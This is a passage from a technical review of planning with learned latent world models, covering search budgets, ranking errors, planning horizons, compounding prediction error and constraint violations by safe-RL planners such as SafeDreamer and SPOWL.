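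Retraining the world model is another option. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* argues that a model trained to predict recorded transitions predicts poorly when a planner uses it to search for new ones. On PushT, DINO-WM's prediction error was larger on trajectories produced by a planner than on expert ones. The paper tests two fine-tuning methods. Adversarial World Modeling perturbs recorded latents and actions in the direction that most increases prediction error, then trains the model to predict the recorded outcome from the perturbed inputs. Online World Modeling executes the planner's plans in the simulator and trains the model on the resulting transitions.

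Adversarial fine-tuning helped gradient planners, raising Adam's success on PointMaze from 24% to 70% without replanning. It did not help CEM on Wall, where success was 30%, against 32% in the paper's own run of the original model. The wrong position labels may explain this, since slightly perturbing mislabelled data does not correct the labels. Online fine-tuning, which adds true outcomes of planned actions, raised CEM's success on Wall to 54% but lowered it on PointMaze from 90% to 62%.

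The DINO-WM paper reported 74% for CEM on Wall, which *Closing the Train-Test Gap* could not reproduce. Tian and colleagues' best single iteration reached 56%, so a different number of iterations would explain at most part of the discrepancy.

Pham and Bera kept LeWM fixed and changed the planner. Their planner starts from actions that a network generates, refines them with gradients and limits them to the allowed range. It also adds a cost based on a decoder that estimates the physical state from each predicted latent. With replanning, mean success over four tasks rose from 77.5% with CEM to 94.8%. The decoder can help when two different states have similar latents, but it uses the same predictions as the original cost, so it can't detect when a predicted latent is wrong.

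### Replanning hides the failures

Most benchmarks report success after the agent has had a chance to replan. On Wall, the released replanning procedure stops each search after 10 iterations, before the decline begins. CEM's first plan solves 54% of the problems, and a second plan raises this to 88%. With the round-trip check, the figures are 66% and 89%. The final figures alone therefore show almost no difference between the two planners, although the first plan fails more often without the check. Replanning raises CEM's success on Wall even more with the adversarially fine-tuned DINO-WM, from 30% to 94%.

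An engineer measuring how often a guardrail fails would need the outcome of every executed plan, because a second plan cannot undo a collision.

Replanning can also add to the optimization pressure. Boney and colleagues start each search from the previous step's solution, so the iterations accumulate over an episode. They report that this worsens the exploitation of model errors. An agent that runs five iterations at every step may therefore have optimized its current plan for far more than five iterations.

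## Wider search and the ranking of candidate plans

More iterations made DINO-WM's plans worse on Wall, but a short search can fail too because it may never sample a plan that works. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) studied both problems by executing the planner's candidates in the simulator and comparing their true outcomes with their predicted costs. They tested JEPA-WM on four tasks and DINO-WM on three of them, with 144 episodes per task.

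The experiments used CEM with two search budgets. The small search scored 320 action sequences, in 5 iterations of 64 samples. The wide search scored 9,000, in 30 iterations of 300 samples, which are the settings of the JEPA-WM release. On Push-T with JEPA-WM, the wide search raised the success rate of a single plan from 12.5% to 67.4%.

### Normalized regret and coverage

Zhang and Li define the true cost $J_i(c)$ of candidate $c$ in episode $i$ as its distance from the goal after execution, divided by the largest distance that counts as success. A candidate therefore succeeds exactly when $J_i(c)<1$. Let $\hat c_i$ be the top-scored candidate, the one with the lowest predicted cost, and let $J_i^*$ and $\bar J_i$ be the lowest and the mean true cost in the batch. The normalized regret is

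$$\mathrm{NR}=\frac{\sum_i\big(J_i(\hat c_i)-J_i^*\big)}{\sum_i\big(\bar J_i-J_i^*\big)} .$$

Normalized regret is 0 if the planner always picks the best candidate and 1 if it does no better than a random pick. Suppose four candidates have true costs of 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.6, and the planner picks the second. Its regret is 0.6 and a random pick would have an average regret of 1.2, so the normalized regret is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. This is better than chance, but the plan still fails if a true cost of 1.2 is too high for the task.

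Coverage is the share of episodes in which at least one candidate succeeds, so it is the highest success rate that choosing among the candidates could reach. The table gives the results for JEPA-WM in percent. The middle three columns describe the last CEM iteration, and the executed plan is the mean of that iteration's elites.

| Task | Sequences scored | Coverage | Top-scored candidate | Random candidate | Executed plan | With replanning |
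|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 320 | 90.3 | 56.2 | 34.0 | 61.8 | 89.6 |
| PointMaze | 9,000 | 91.7 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 77.1 | 91.0 |
| Push-T | 320 | 26.4 | 18.1 | 1.8 | 12.5 | 36.1 |
| Push-T | 9,000 | 68.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 68.1 |
| Wall | 320 | 36.1 | 29.9 | 3.9 | 27.1 | 54.9 |
| Wall | 9,000 | 84.0 | 74.3 | 71.7 | 73.6 | 87.5 |

With the small search, PointMaze plans fail mainly because the planner selects the wrong candidate. The last batch contains a successful candidate in 130 episodes, but the top-scored one succeeds in only 81. On Push-T and Wall, plans fail mainly because most batches contain no successful candidate.

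After the wide search, the top-scored candidate does about as well as a random one. The predicted cost still helps the search, because CEM uses it to choose the elites in every iteration. On Push-T, that selection raised the success rate of a random final candidate from 1.8% to 66.7%.

At the end of the wide search on Push-T, the choice among final candidates also rarely affects success. All 300 candidates succeed in 85 episodes, all fail in 45, and outcomes differ in only 14. PointMaze is a better test of the ranking because outcomes differ in 82 episodes. In those episodes, the top-scored candidate succeeds 72.0% of the time and a random one 74.1%.

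The last column shows the effect of replanning after every block of five actions, which multiplies the total search by six. To separate the effect of extra search from that of new observations, Zhang and Li also tested a single Push-T plan with the same total of 1,920 sequences, sampling 384 per iteration. This single wide search succeeded in 48.6% of episodes, compared with 36.1% for replanning with small searches. On PointMaze, replanning with small searches did better, succeeding in 89.6% of episodes compared with 77.1% for a single wide search.

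### Why the last candidates are the hardest to rank

Zhang and Li measured normalized regret only for the small search. With JEPA-WM, regret rose from 0.39 in the first iteration to 0.61 in the last on PointMaze, and from 0.31 to 0.58 on Push-T. It barely changed on Wall (0.37 and 0.38). On MetaWorld reach-wall, a robot-arm task, it rose from 0.34 to 0.94, which is close to random.

This is probably because late candidates are so similar that the model's errors affect their ranking more, as in the Wall experiment by Tian and colleagues.

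Normalized regret is relative to the spread of the batch, so a higher value does not mean a worse plan. For example, if the average regret of a random pick fell from 4 in the first iteration to 1 in the last, normalized values of 0.31 and 0.58 would correspond to actual regrets of 1.24 and 0.58.

### Removing the predictor's error

Zhang and Li separated the predictor's errors from other errors with a control called the observed score, which is the latent distance between the image the simulator actually reaches and the goal. Any regret that remains under this score comes from the encoder or the distance formula. The table gives the normalized regret in the last iteration of the small search.

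| Task | JEPA-WM, predicted | JEPA-WM, observed | DINO-WM, predicted | DINO-WM, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Push-T | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Wall | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| MetaWorld | 0.94 | 0.83 | – | – |

The predictor causes nearly all the regret on PointMaze, but most of the regret on Push-T would remain even with a perfect predictor. One plausible explanation is that Push-T's true cost is the larger of a position error and an angle error, whereas the latent distance averages over all the image features. A small rotation of the block may therefore determine the true cost while barely changing the latent distance.

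A second control shows that the observed score depends on the goal. When Zhang and Li scored the reached images against another episode's goal, the normalized regret rose to 1.25 on PointMaze and 1.05 on Push-T.

Zhang and Li trained a new cost for PointMaze that estimates how many steps separate two states. It ranked fixed candidates better, cutting average regret from 2.64 to 1.33, but planning with it succeeded less often. The original planner succeeded in 33 of 48 episodes, compared with 28 when the new cost was used for the final choice and 21 when it was used throughout the search. Part of the problem was that the new cost and the success test had different targets. The test counts only position, but in 25 of the 28 cases across the two variants where only the original planner succeeded, the plan selected using the new cost ended closer to the goal in position and velocity combined.

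### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Zhang and Li found large gains from wider search, while Tian and colleagues found losses from longer search. Zhang and Li executed only the final plan at each of two budgets, so their design could not have detected a peak between them. In Tian and colleagues' study, success on Wall peaked at 56% and fell to 39% by the 30th iteration. If it had been 20% after the first iteration, measuring only the first and 30th would have shown a rise and missed the peak. On Push-T, Zhang and Li's extra run with 1,920 sequences adds a third point, and success rises at each step, from 12.5% to 48.6% to 67.4%.

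The experiments also differ in their settings. The right-hand column describes the DINO-WM experiment on Wall, where the decline was steepest.

| Setting | Zhang and Li | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM checkpoint | Baseline from the JEPA-WM release | DINO-WM's own release |
| Iterations × samples | 5 × 64 and 30 × 300 | 30 × 300 |
| Elites | 8 and 10 | 30 |
| Plan length | 6 blocks, 30 steps | 5 blocks, 25 steps |
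| Plan executed | After the last iteration | After every iteration |
| Episodes or problems | 144 | 148 |

Weaker selection does not explain why Zhang and Li's wide search did well. Keeping 10 of 300 samples applies about 3.4 nats of selection per iteration, compared with 2.3 for keeping 30. But stricter selection also narrows the distribution sooner, so later iterations may change the plan less.

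The two teams get nearly the same results for JEPA-WM. The next table gives the success rate of a single plan after 30 iterations of 300 samples.

| Model and task | Zhang and Li | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA-WM, Push-T | 67% | 67% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | 74% | 71% |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | 62% | 92% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | 65% | 39% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | 75% | 100% |

The large differences are all between DINO-WM checkpoints, and they go in both directions. Cleaner training data probably does not explain the better result on Wall, because Zhang and Li noticed the same mismatch between images and stored positions in the released Wall data.

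The studies also agree that long search does little harm on Push-T, where Tian and colleagues' adversarial rates were at most 8%. The apparent contradiction therefore comes mostly from differences in task and checkpoint, and from the lack of measurements between Zhang and Li's two budgets.

### Telling under-search from a wrong score

Both too little search and a wrong score produce failed plans, but they need different remedies. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, tell them apart by scoring a plan they already know works. Let $\bar a$ be the known solution, $\mathcal C$ the candidates CEM tried and $\hat C$ the predicted cost. A failure is a search failure if

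$$\hat C(\bar a)<\min_{a\in\mathcal C}\hat C(a),$$

because the planner would have preferred the solution if it had sampled it. Otherwise it is a scoring failure, in which the planner prefers something it tried to a plan that works. The failures that Tian and colleagues call adversarial are of the second kind. On all 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems where they could compare the two, the failing final plan had a lower predicted cost than the earlier successful one.

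Jia and colleagues applied the test to Push-T and to short tasks from Meta-World, then repeated the search with four times as many samples.

| Task and model | Failures | Search failures | Successes, normal search | Successes, 4× samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, DINO-WM | 34 | 29 | 62 of 96 | 70 of 96 |
| Push-T, JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 | 68 of 96 | 70 of 96 |
| Meta-World, DINO-WM | 67 | 0 | 45 of 112 | 43 of 112 |
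| Meta-World, JEPA-WM | 85 | 0 | 27 of 112 | 34 of 112 |

With DINO-WM, extra samples helped on Push-T but not on Meta-World. The gain of seven tasks with JEPA-WM on Meta-World could be chance ($p=0.21$). The wider search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of the 112 Meta-World tasks, but the change in predicted cost was almost uncorrelated with the change in true cost (−0.10 and −0.02 for the two models). On Push-T the correlations were 0.51 and 0.24.

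A simple error model explains the difference. The planner picks the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, so that plan's true cost can exceed the best candidate's by at most the difference between their prediction errors. For $N$ candidates fixed in advance, the expected excess is at most $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ if the errors are independent of the true costs and have mean zero and light tails of scale $\sigma$. Going from 320 to 9,000 candidates raises this limit by only about a quarter. A wider search is therefore likely to help when $\sigma$ is small and the extra candidates include much better plans. CEM doesn't fix its candidates in advance, so the bound doesn't directly apply to it; its samples depend on earlier errors.

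Jia and colleagues tested whether the model's errors matter, and not just the task, by storing DINO-WM's predictor at lower numerical precision while keeping the Push-T tasks and the planner the same. Scoring failures made up 22% of all failures at full precision, 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits.

Recorded demonstrations helped in both cases. On Push-T with DINO-WM, starting CEM from demonstrated action sequences raised the number of successes from 62 to 80. On 168 new Meta-World tasks, the best approach was to execute the average of the 30 closest demonstrations without using the world model. This solved 127 tasks, while using the model to choose among the same demonstrations solved at most 87.

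The test needs a known solution for every problem, and even when it identifies a search failure, a larger search might not succeed. The same distinction applies to a guardrail. A planner that never samples a feasible safe plan may need more search, but one that ranks an unsafe plan above a known safe one is scoring plans incorrectly, and more search could make the problem worse.

### True dynamics with the same search

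Another way to look for the cause of a failure is to replace the predictor with the simulator. In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) did this for LeWM on Two-Room and Cube, with 600 episodes per task, and kept the encoder, the latent cost and the CEM budget of 30 iterations of 300 samples unchanged. The success rate fell from 87.7% to 85.5% on Two-Room and rose from 66.2% to 76.8% on Cube.

The gain on Cube may be larger than it looks. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) reports that a robot arm that does nothing succeeds in 56% of another set of episodes with goals 25 steps away. If the rate were the same here, perfect dynamics would have raised success on the episodes that require action from 23% to 47%.

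In 86 of the 87 failed Two-Room episodes and 127 of the 139 failed Cube episodes, none of the candidates recorded at either planning step reached the goal. Gao, Han and colleagues conclude that the search was the bottleneck. In support of this, starting CEM from a retrieved demonstration, with the learned predictor and the same cost, raised success to 98.2% on Two-Room and 88.3% on Cube.

But the cost can also make a search miss the goal. When a recorded batch contained any successful candidates, they made up about 93–95% of the batch, which suggests that the recordings came from late iterations, after CEM had narrowed its search. When a batch contained none, CEM may have sampled a successful plan earlier and discarded it. Sommer and Schilling also ran CEM with LeWM on this task, using the same number of samples and iterations. Changing only the cost, from latent distance to a learned estimate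 of the steps remaining, raised success from 84% to 100%.

A wider search and a better cost can both fix the same failure. A latent distance may be lowest at the goal but still rank plans that move toward the wall above plans that detour through the door. CEM then discards the detours before any of them reaches the goal. This would count as a search failure under Jia and colleagues' test, even though a better cost would also fix it.

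### A planner that stops improving after eight steps

Sommer and Schilling replaced CEM with RP1, a neural network trained to improve plans. At each step, RP1 receives the current plan, its predicted cost and the gradient of that cost, and outputs a revised plan. It used 9 rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for CEM, and succeeded more often in nearly every comparison. Its success rate rose with the number of refinement steps up to eight, and further steps made no noticeable difference.

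This plateau is weak evidence that a longer search is harmless. Sommer and Schilling trained RP1 with eight steps, and they limit its actions to within 2.5 standard deviations of the demonstrated ones, which keeps its plans closer to the training data. The small number of rollouts also understates the optimization pressure, because thousands of training updates had already adjusted the network to lower the cost predicted by the same world model.

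RP1 exploited the world model's errors. In some failed Cube episodes, the gripper missed the cube, but LeWM predicted that the cube would stick to it. Sommer and Schilling fine-tuned the world model on episodes that RP1 had produced, then retrained RP1. Success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWM and from 85.3% to 93.3% with PLDM, another latent world model.

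## Longer planning horizons

The experiments so far varied the number of samples, the number of iterations or the temperature, and kept the plan length fixed. At a fixed horizon $H$, a planner with a larger $N$ or $K$ searches the same set of plans more thoroughly for the lowest value of the same cost. Changing $H$ changes both the plans and the cost, so a planner at $H=20$ solves a different problem from one at $H=5$.

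A longer horizon mainly helps a planner foresee problems while it can still avoid them. Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s, needs 1 m to stop and plans in steps of 0.1 s. At full speed, a five-step plan covers only half a metre, so by the time a wall appears in the prediction, the robot can no longer avoid it. More samples cannot help at that point, even with a perfect model. Hopper fell over under a perfect scorer for a similar reason.

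Good long plans are also harder to find. If half of the possible actions at each step are acceptable, one in 32 random five-step plans has only acceptable actions, compared with about one in a billion thirty-step plans. CEM does better than random sampling because it improves its plans gradually, but it still has six times as many actions to adjust in a thirty-step plan as in a five-step one. For problems with $A$ possible actions per step, *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) gives an upper bound of $T^2A^W$ on the samples an algorithm needs, where $T$ is the episode length and $W$ is how many steps it must look ahead. With four actions, each extra step of lookahead multiplies the bound by four.

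A longer horizon also changes the cost. If the cost depends only on the final latent, $H$ sets when the robot should be at the goal. If a guardrail penalty adds up over all steps while the task cost counts only the last one, going from 5 to 30 steps gives the guardrail six times as many terms and shifts the balance between safety and task. A hard limit on every step rejects more safe plans as the horizon grows. If the learned hazard cost raises a false alarm on 2% of predicted steps, independently, a safe plan passes the check 90% of the time at 5 steps and 55% at 30.

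### How prediction errors compound

In a rollout, an error at one step carries over to all later ones. Suppose the predictor overstates the robot's distance from a wall by 1 cm at every step, and each step also multiplies the existing error by a factor $g$. After $H$ steps the error in centimetres is

$$e_H=1+g+\dots+g^{H-1}=\frac{g^H-1}{g-1},$$

or simply $H$ if $g=1$.

| Growth factor $g$ | Error at 5 steps | At 10 steps | At 20 steps | First step with an error over 10 cm |
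|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4 cm | 4.5 cm | 4.9 cm | none |
| 1.0 | 5 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm | 11 |
| 1.2 | 7.4 cm | 26 cm | 187 cm | 7 |

When the factor is below 1, the system is stable and small differences shrink over time. With a factor of 1.2 and a guardrail that requires 10 cm of clearance, the planner could accept a plan that hits the wall at step 7. Replanning resets the error at each new observation, so predictions for the steps the robot is about to execute stay fairly accurate. Errors at later steps still matter because they can lead the robot into a position it cannot safely leave.

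Random errors grow more slowly, but search favors plans whose errors make them look better. If each step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 cm and $g=1$, the total error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt H$ cm. A planner that picks the plan with the largest predicted clearance from 300 equally good ones then overstates that plan's clearance by $2.9\sqrt H$ cm on average, which is 6.5 cm at 5 steps and 13 cm at 20.

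*The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* measured how quickly a world model loses task-relevant information during a rollout. A probe (a small classifier that takes the latent as input) had an AUROC of 0.85 on latents based on real observations. The same probe had an AUROC of 0.71 on latents predicted 15 steps ahead, so the loss came from the predictor. Disagreement within the planner's ensemble was barely better than chance at detecting obstacles, with an AUROC of 0.52.

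Predicting several steps at once can let a planner look further ahead with less compounding error. The model in *Beyond the Next Step* (2026) takes a segment of several actions and predicts the latent at its end. With segments of five actions, a 20-step plan needs 4 chained predictions instead of 20. But the model doesn't predict the states within a segment, so a guardrail's hazard cost can't check them.

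A model's one-step accuracy is a poor guide to how well it plans over many steps. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three checkpoints of LeWM on TwoRoom, and the one with the lowest one-step error was the worst planner for distant goals. At the larger of two search budgets, changing only the distance to the goal moved success between 14% and 80%. The checkpoints also differed in how much history they used, so prediction accuracy may not explain the difference in planning.

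### Why a shorter horizon can give better policies

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that planning less far ahead can improve results even when computation is unlimited. It studied problems with a finite number of states and actions. The planner estimates a model from $n$ observed outcomes of each action in each state, then finds the policy that is best in that model. The planner weights a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which gives an effective horizon of $h=1/(1-\gamma)$. The policy is then evaluated in the true environment at a longer horizon $h_{\text{eval}}$.

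Jiang and colleagues treat planning as a form of model fitting. In supervised learning, a flexible class of functions can fit the noise in a small dataset, so a simpler class may do better on new data. In planning, the estimated model takes the place of the training data, and the candidate functions are the policies that could be optimal under some dynamics. They prove that this set of policies never shrinks as the horizon grows. At $\gamma=0$ it contains one policy, barring ties, because only the immediate reward matters. Near $\gamma=1$ it contains at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ of the $|A|^{|S|}$ possible policies, for $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions.

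Written in terms of $h$, their bound on the lost value is

$$R_{\max}\,(h_{\text{eval}}-h)\;+\;2R_{\max}\,h^2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_h|}{\delta}}\,.$$

The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, where rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and $|\Pi_h|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal at horizon $h$. The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and it falls as $h$ grows. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, and it rises at least as fast as $h^2$. If we treat the logarithm as a constant and call the square root $c$, the bound is lowest at $h=1/(4c)$. The best horizon then grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$, so doubling it takes four times the data.

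The bound is far too pessimistic to set a horizon in practice. With 10 states, 2 actions and $\delta=0.05$, using it to choose the horizon would give 10 steps only after about 11,000 observations of every action in every state. The experiments still agree with the bound qualitatively. On 1,000 random problems of that size, with 5 to 50 recorded trajectories of ten steps each, the average best $\gamma$ rose with the amount of data but stayed below 0.65, a horizon of less than three steps, compared with 100 in the evaluation. As $\gamma$ increased, the policy's value in the estimated model kept improving while its true value improved and then fell, which is overoptimization caused by a longer horizon instead of a larger search budget.

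A similar pattern appears even when the model has no error. Jiang and colleagues ran UCT, a tree-search planner, with an accurate simulator and 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 sampled trajectories. An intermediate planning depth was best for each number of trajectories, and the best depth increased with that number. A planner that gets worse at long horizons may therefore just need more samples.

The theory covers sampling error in a table of transition probabilities, but a neural predictor also makes systematic errors that more data of the same kind may not remove. The theory also deals with average reward over time, whereas a guardrail has to prevent single events. The robot that needs 1 m to stop has a minimum safe horizon, however poor its model is. If the model isn't accurate that far ahead, the robot has to slow down or use a better model.

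### Scoring a step the agent never executes

A planner that scores only the final latent but replans before the plan ends may score a state that the agent never reaches. Suppose a robot is two steps from its goal and plans five steps ahead. Waiting for three steps and then moving has the same cost as moving at once and then staying put, since both plans end at the goal. If the robot chooses to wait and replans after executing the first two steps of that plan, it is still two steps away and faces the same choice, so it could wait forever even with a perfect model.

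*Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (Vesessook and Yang, ICML 2026 workshop) studied this mismatch in LeWM-type world models and found that scoring only the state at step $H$ could make a usable model look bad. Scoring the last step the agent would execute repaired planning on PushT and TwoRoom. A running cost, which counts the steps along the way, substantially repaired it on the wider set of standard tasks.

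Better timing was not enough on TwoRoom Far Door, a deceptive navigation task. The best latent cost reached 26.5% success, even with a learned value estimate. Planning through waypoints, with a local controller to reach each one, succeeded 78.8% to 92.7% of the time. Retrieving the nearest recorded example was also a strong baseline, so the recorded data may explain much of the high success rates.

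The planner in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* can have this mismatch, while the one in *Causal-JEPA* (2026) avoids it by executing all five steps of each plan. Scoring only the executed steps would be a poor fix for a guardrail, because a guardrail is meant to check further ahead.

### How far ahead latent world models can plan

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) varied the rollout length and the distance to the target separately. They trained predictors on five frozen visual encoders and tested them on simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. One control step covers two simulator actions, and expert demonstrations take 16 to 53 control steps. A plan's cost is the smallest cosine distance between any of its $H$ predicted latents and the target latent.

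In the offline test, the model scores the expert's next actions and 100 random alternatives against a later frame from the demonstration. The expert percentile is the percentage of random sequences that score better than the expert, so 0 is perfect and 50 is chance. The plannable range is the largest tested distance at which the percentile is 10 or less. The table gives the average percentile on four tasks for a V-JEPA 2.1 predictor trained on five-step rollouts.

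| Rollout length $H$ | Target 5 steps ahead | Target 10 steps ahead | Target 20 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 32.9 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 15.7 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With five-step rollouts, the plannable range was 5 to 10 steps across the five encoders. Making the predictor 81 times larger did not extend this range. With V-JEPA 2.1, training on five-step rollouts instead of single steps raised the range from 5 to 10 steps, and longer training rollouts did not increase it further. On the drawer-closing task, the five-step rollout ranked the expert sequence behind 75% of random sequences when the target was 20 steps away, so more search using that score would favour the wrong plans.

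The perfect scores at $H=20$ depend on comparing the expert's actions with random sequences, which are easy to tell apart from them. When Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the random sequences with slightly altered versions of the expert's actions, the percentile rose to 12 for moderate changes and 25 for small ones. CEM's late iterations involve the same harder comparison between similar sequences.

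Alrasheed and colleagues then let the planner control the arm on 16 tasks, running 20 episodes of each. The goal was an image of the completed task. CEM ran three iterations per plan. With replanning, the arm executed one control step before the planner made a new plan, while without replanning the planner saw only the first observation.

| $H$ | Samples per iteration | Predicted steps per plan | Replanning from observations | Success |
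|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 1,500 | yes | 30% |
| 30 | 17 | 1,530 | yes | 47% |
| 30 | 100 | 9,000 | yes | 52% |
| 5 | 100 | 1,500 | no | 23% |
| 30 | 100 | 9,000 | no | 36% |

Longer plans helped even with the same total computation, so compounding error over 30 steps did not cancel the benefit. But they did not help in every case. Without replanning, success at closing a door fell from 85% to 35%. Sampling more candidates could not replace a longer horizon. On three tasks that the planner always failed, ten times as many candidates still produced no successes in 60 episodes.

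Short plans often fail to reach distant targets even when the dynamics are perfect. Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the world model with the simulator and scored plans by true distance to the target. With five-step rollouts, success fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from 5 to 20 steps away. The learned model reached 40% at 20 steps, so prediction error can't be the main cause. A good plan may first have to move away from the target, for example to position the gripper, and a short rollout ends before the plan gets closer again. When the target is far away, all the candidate plans also end at nearly the same distance from it.

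Jia and colleagues found similar effects of distance. On Push-T, doubling the distance to the goal turned half of DINO-WM's failures into scoring failures. The official Meta-World protocol for their models puts the goal 100 steps ahead, too far to reach in six planning steps. In all 44 failures there, the planner ranked one of its own candidates above the expert's first 30 actions.

Closer targets helped more than longer rollouts. The five-step planner succeeded in 76% of episodes when given subgoals five steps ahead, but those subgoals came from an expert's run of the same episode. A guardrail has no equivalent of a subgoal, because a five-step plan ends before it reaches a hazard 20 steps away.

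These results are compatible with those of Jiang and colleagues. Their planners lost value by planning too far ahead with a poor model, while the five-step planners on Meta-World stopped short of the goal they were scored against. Alrasheed and colleagues did not test horizons beyond 30 steps, where success on Meta-World may also fall.

### What a horizon sweep has to hold fixed

Any of these effects can change the violation rates that a later section reports at several horizons, so a sweep over $H$ has to keep the other settings constant. The model should have the same frozen weights at every $H$. Changing the training rollout length alone doubled the plannable range of V-JEPA 2.1, so retraining for each horizon would mix the effect of training with the effect of the planning horizon.

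$N$ and $K$ should also stay fixed as $H$ grows, so that the planner tries the same number of actions at every step of the plan. Total computation then grows in proportion to $H$. Fixing total computation instead leaves fewer samples for longer plans. In a test on eight tasks with targets 20 steps away, this lowered drawer-opening success from 100% to 75%, while 20-step plans with the full number of samples kept it at 100%. Even with equal effort per step, samples cover the larger space of longer plans more thinly, so each horizon needs runs at several values of $N$ and a control with true dynamics.

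The agent should execute the same number of steps before replanning, whatever the planning horizon. If it executed the whole plan, a longer horizon would also mean more time without new observations.

The scoring rule is the hardest thing to hold fixed as the planning horizon $H$ grows. The sum of hazard costs over a plan grows with $H$, while averaging makes a single collision count one-sixth as much in a 30-step plan as in a 5-step one. With a limit on the highest predicted cost of any step, that collision counts the same at any plan length, but false alarms still become more common in longer plans.

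For each violation, the experimenter can also examine the plan the agent chose at the last moment when a safe plan existed. If the hazard lay beyond the end of that plan, the horizon was too short. If the hazard lay within the plan and the model predicted no contact, the prediction or the learned cost was wrong.

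## Constraint violations by planners with learned safety costs

The experiments described so far scored planners by return or by whether they reached a goal. A smaller group of studies counts true constraint violations by planners that use a learned safety cost. Most of them use Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot earns reward for reaching goals, pushing a box or pressing buttons. The simulator records a cost whenever the robot enters a hazard zone or touches a fragile or moving object.

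### How SafeDreamer searches under a constraint

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, built an agent that plans with constrained CEM. Its world model encodes camera images, and further networks predict the reward and cost of each step from the latent. The planner draws 500 action sequences in each of 6 iterations and looks 15 steps ahead. It scales the predicted cost of each sequence up to a whole episode of $L$ steps and counts the sequence as safe if

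$$\frac{L}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\hat C_t < b ,$$

leaving out a discount factor close to 1. If enough sequences pass, the planner ranks only those, by predicted reward. If too few pass, it ranks all of them by predicted cost and keeps the cheapest. It has no fallback such as braking, so it executes an action either way.

For camera input, Huang and colleagues set the limit $b$ to 2 rather than zero because the trained cost network predicts a small positive cost even in completely safe states, so a limit of zero could reject every plan. The planner scales each plan's predicted cost up to a full episode of 1,000 steps, so a plan passes if its predicted costs sum to less than 0.03 before scaling. A single step with a predicted cost of 1 would scale up to 67, so a plan that hits a hazard can pass only if the model fails to predict nearly all of the cost.

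A second version of the agent adds a Lagrangian penalty. When it ranks the safe sequences, it subtracts the predicted cost, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, from the predicted reward. The predicted cost includes a critic's estimate of the cost after the plan ends, because a hazard may lie beyond the horizon. The weight rises when the true cost of completed episodes exceeds the limit, so true violations correct the planner only in later episodes.

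Huang and colleagues report nearly zero safety cost on five camera-based tasks. Their headline figure, a 94.3% reduction in cost at about the same reward as earlier model-based methods, comes from a third version of their method, which uses the world model to train a policy and does not search when it acts. They also ran constrained CEM on the true simulator, with 150 samples and no critic, and it still struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles. They attribute this to the short horizon. They did not vary any planner's search budget.

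### Setting the limit when the cost is learned

A low cost may only mean that the robot hardly moves, because every episode starts in a safe place and a robot that stays there never violates a constraint. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, compared several agents that received lidar and body-sensor readings instead of images. The table gives the mean reward and cost per episode on two tasks after 5 million training steps. In both tasks, a robot steers to a series of goals among hazards, and PointGoal2 has more hazards.

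| Agent | PointGoal1 reward | PointGoal1 cost | PointGoal2 reward | PointGoal2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, no safety cost | 27.5 | 52.3 ± 8.6 | 27.4 | 179.0 ± 12.2 |
| SafeDreamer | 12.0 | 10.3 ± 9.5 | 5.2 | 0 ± 0 |
| SPOWL | 26.9 | 1.5 ± 1.1 | 13.7 | 4.8 ± 1.2 |

SafeDreamer had no cost on PointGoal2 but earned only a fifth of the reward of TD-MPC2, a planner that ignores safety.

Latyshev and colleagues designed SPOWL after finding that no fixed limit worked well in constrained CEM. Low limits stopped the agent from exploring, and higher ones let violations rise steeply. SPOWL compares each sampled plan with plans from a policy trained to be safe, and keeps it only if its predicted reward is at least the policy's average and its predicted cost is at most the policy's average. Errors that are equal across all plans cancel out in this comparison, but an error on a single plan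 doesn't, as in the spill example. Before executing the planned action, SPOWL also compares it with the policy's action, but both comparisons rely on the same learned cost values, so a plan whose cost is underestimated can pass both.

SPOWL trains five networks to predict long-run cost, and Latyshev and colleagues tested how to combine their estimates. When the training target used the lowest estimate, the agent underestimated cost, which led to dangerous constraint violations during actual operation. Using the highest estimate made the agent too cautious, so they used the average. Taking the lowest of several estimates introduces the same bias as picking the plan with the lowest predicted cost.

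### Adding model error to the cost

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bound how much a learned model can understate the cost of a policy. Suppose $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as the model's prediction error for every state and action. Then the true expected cost satisfies

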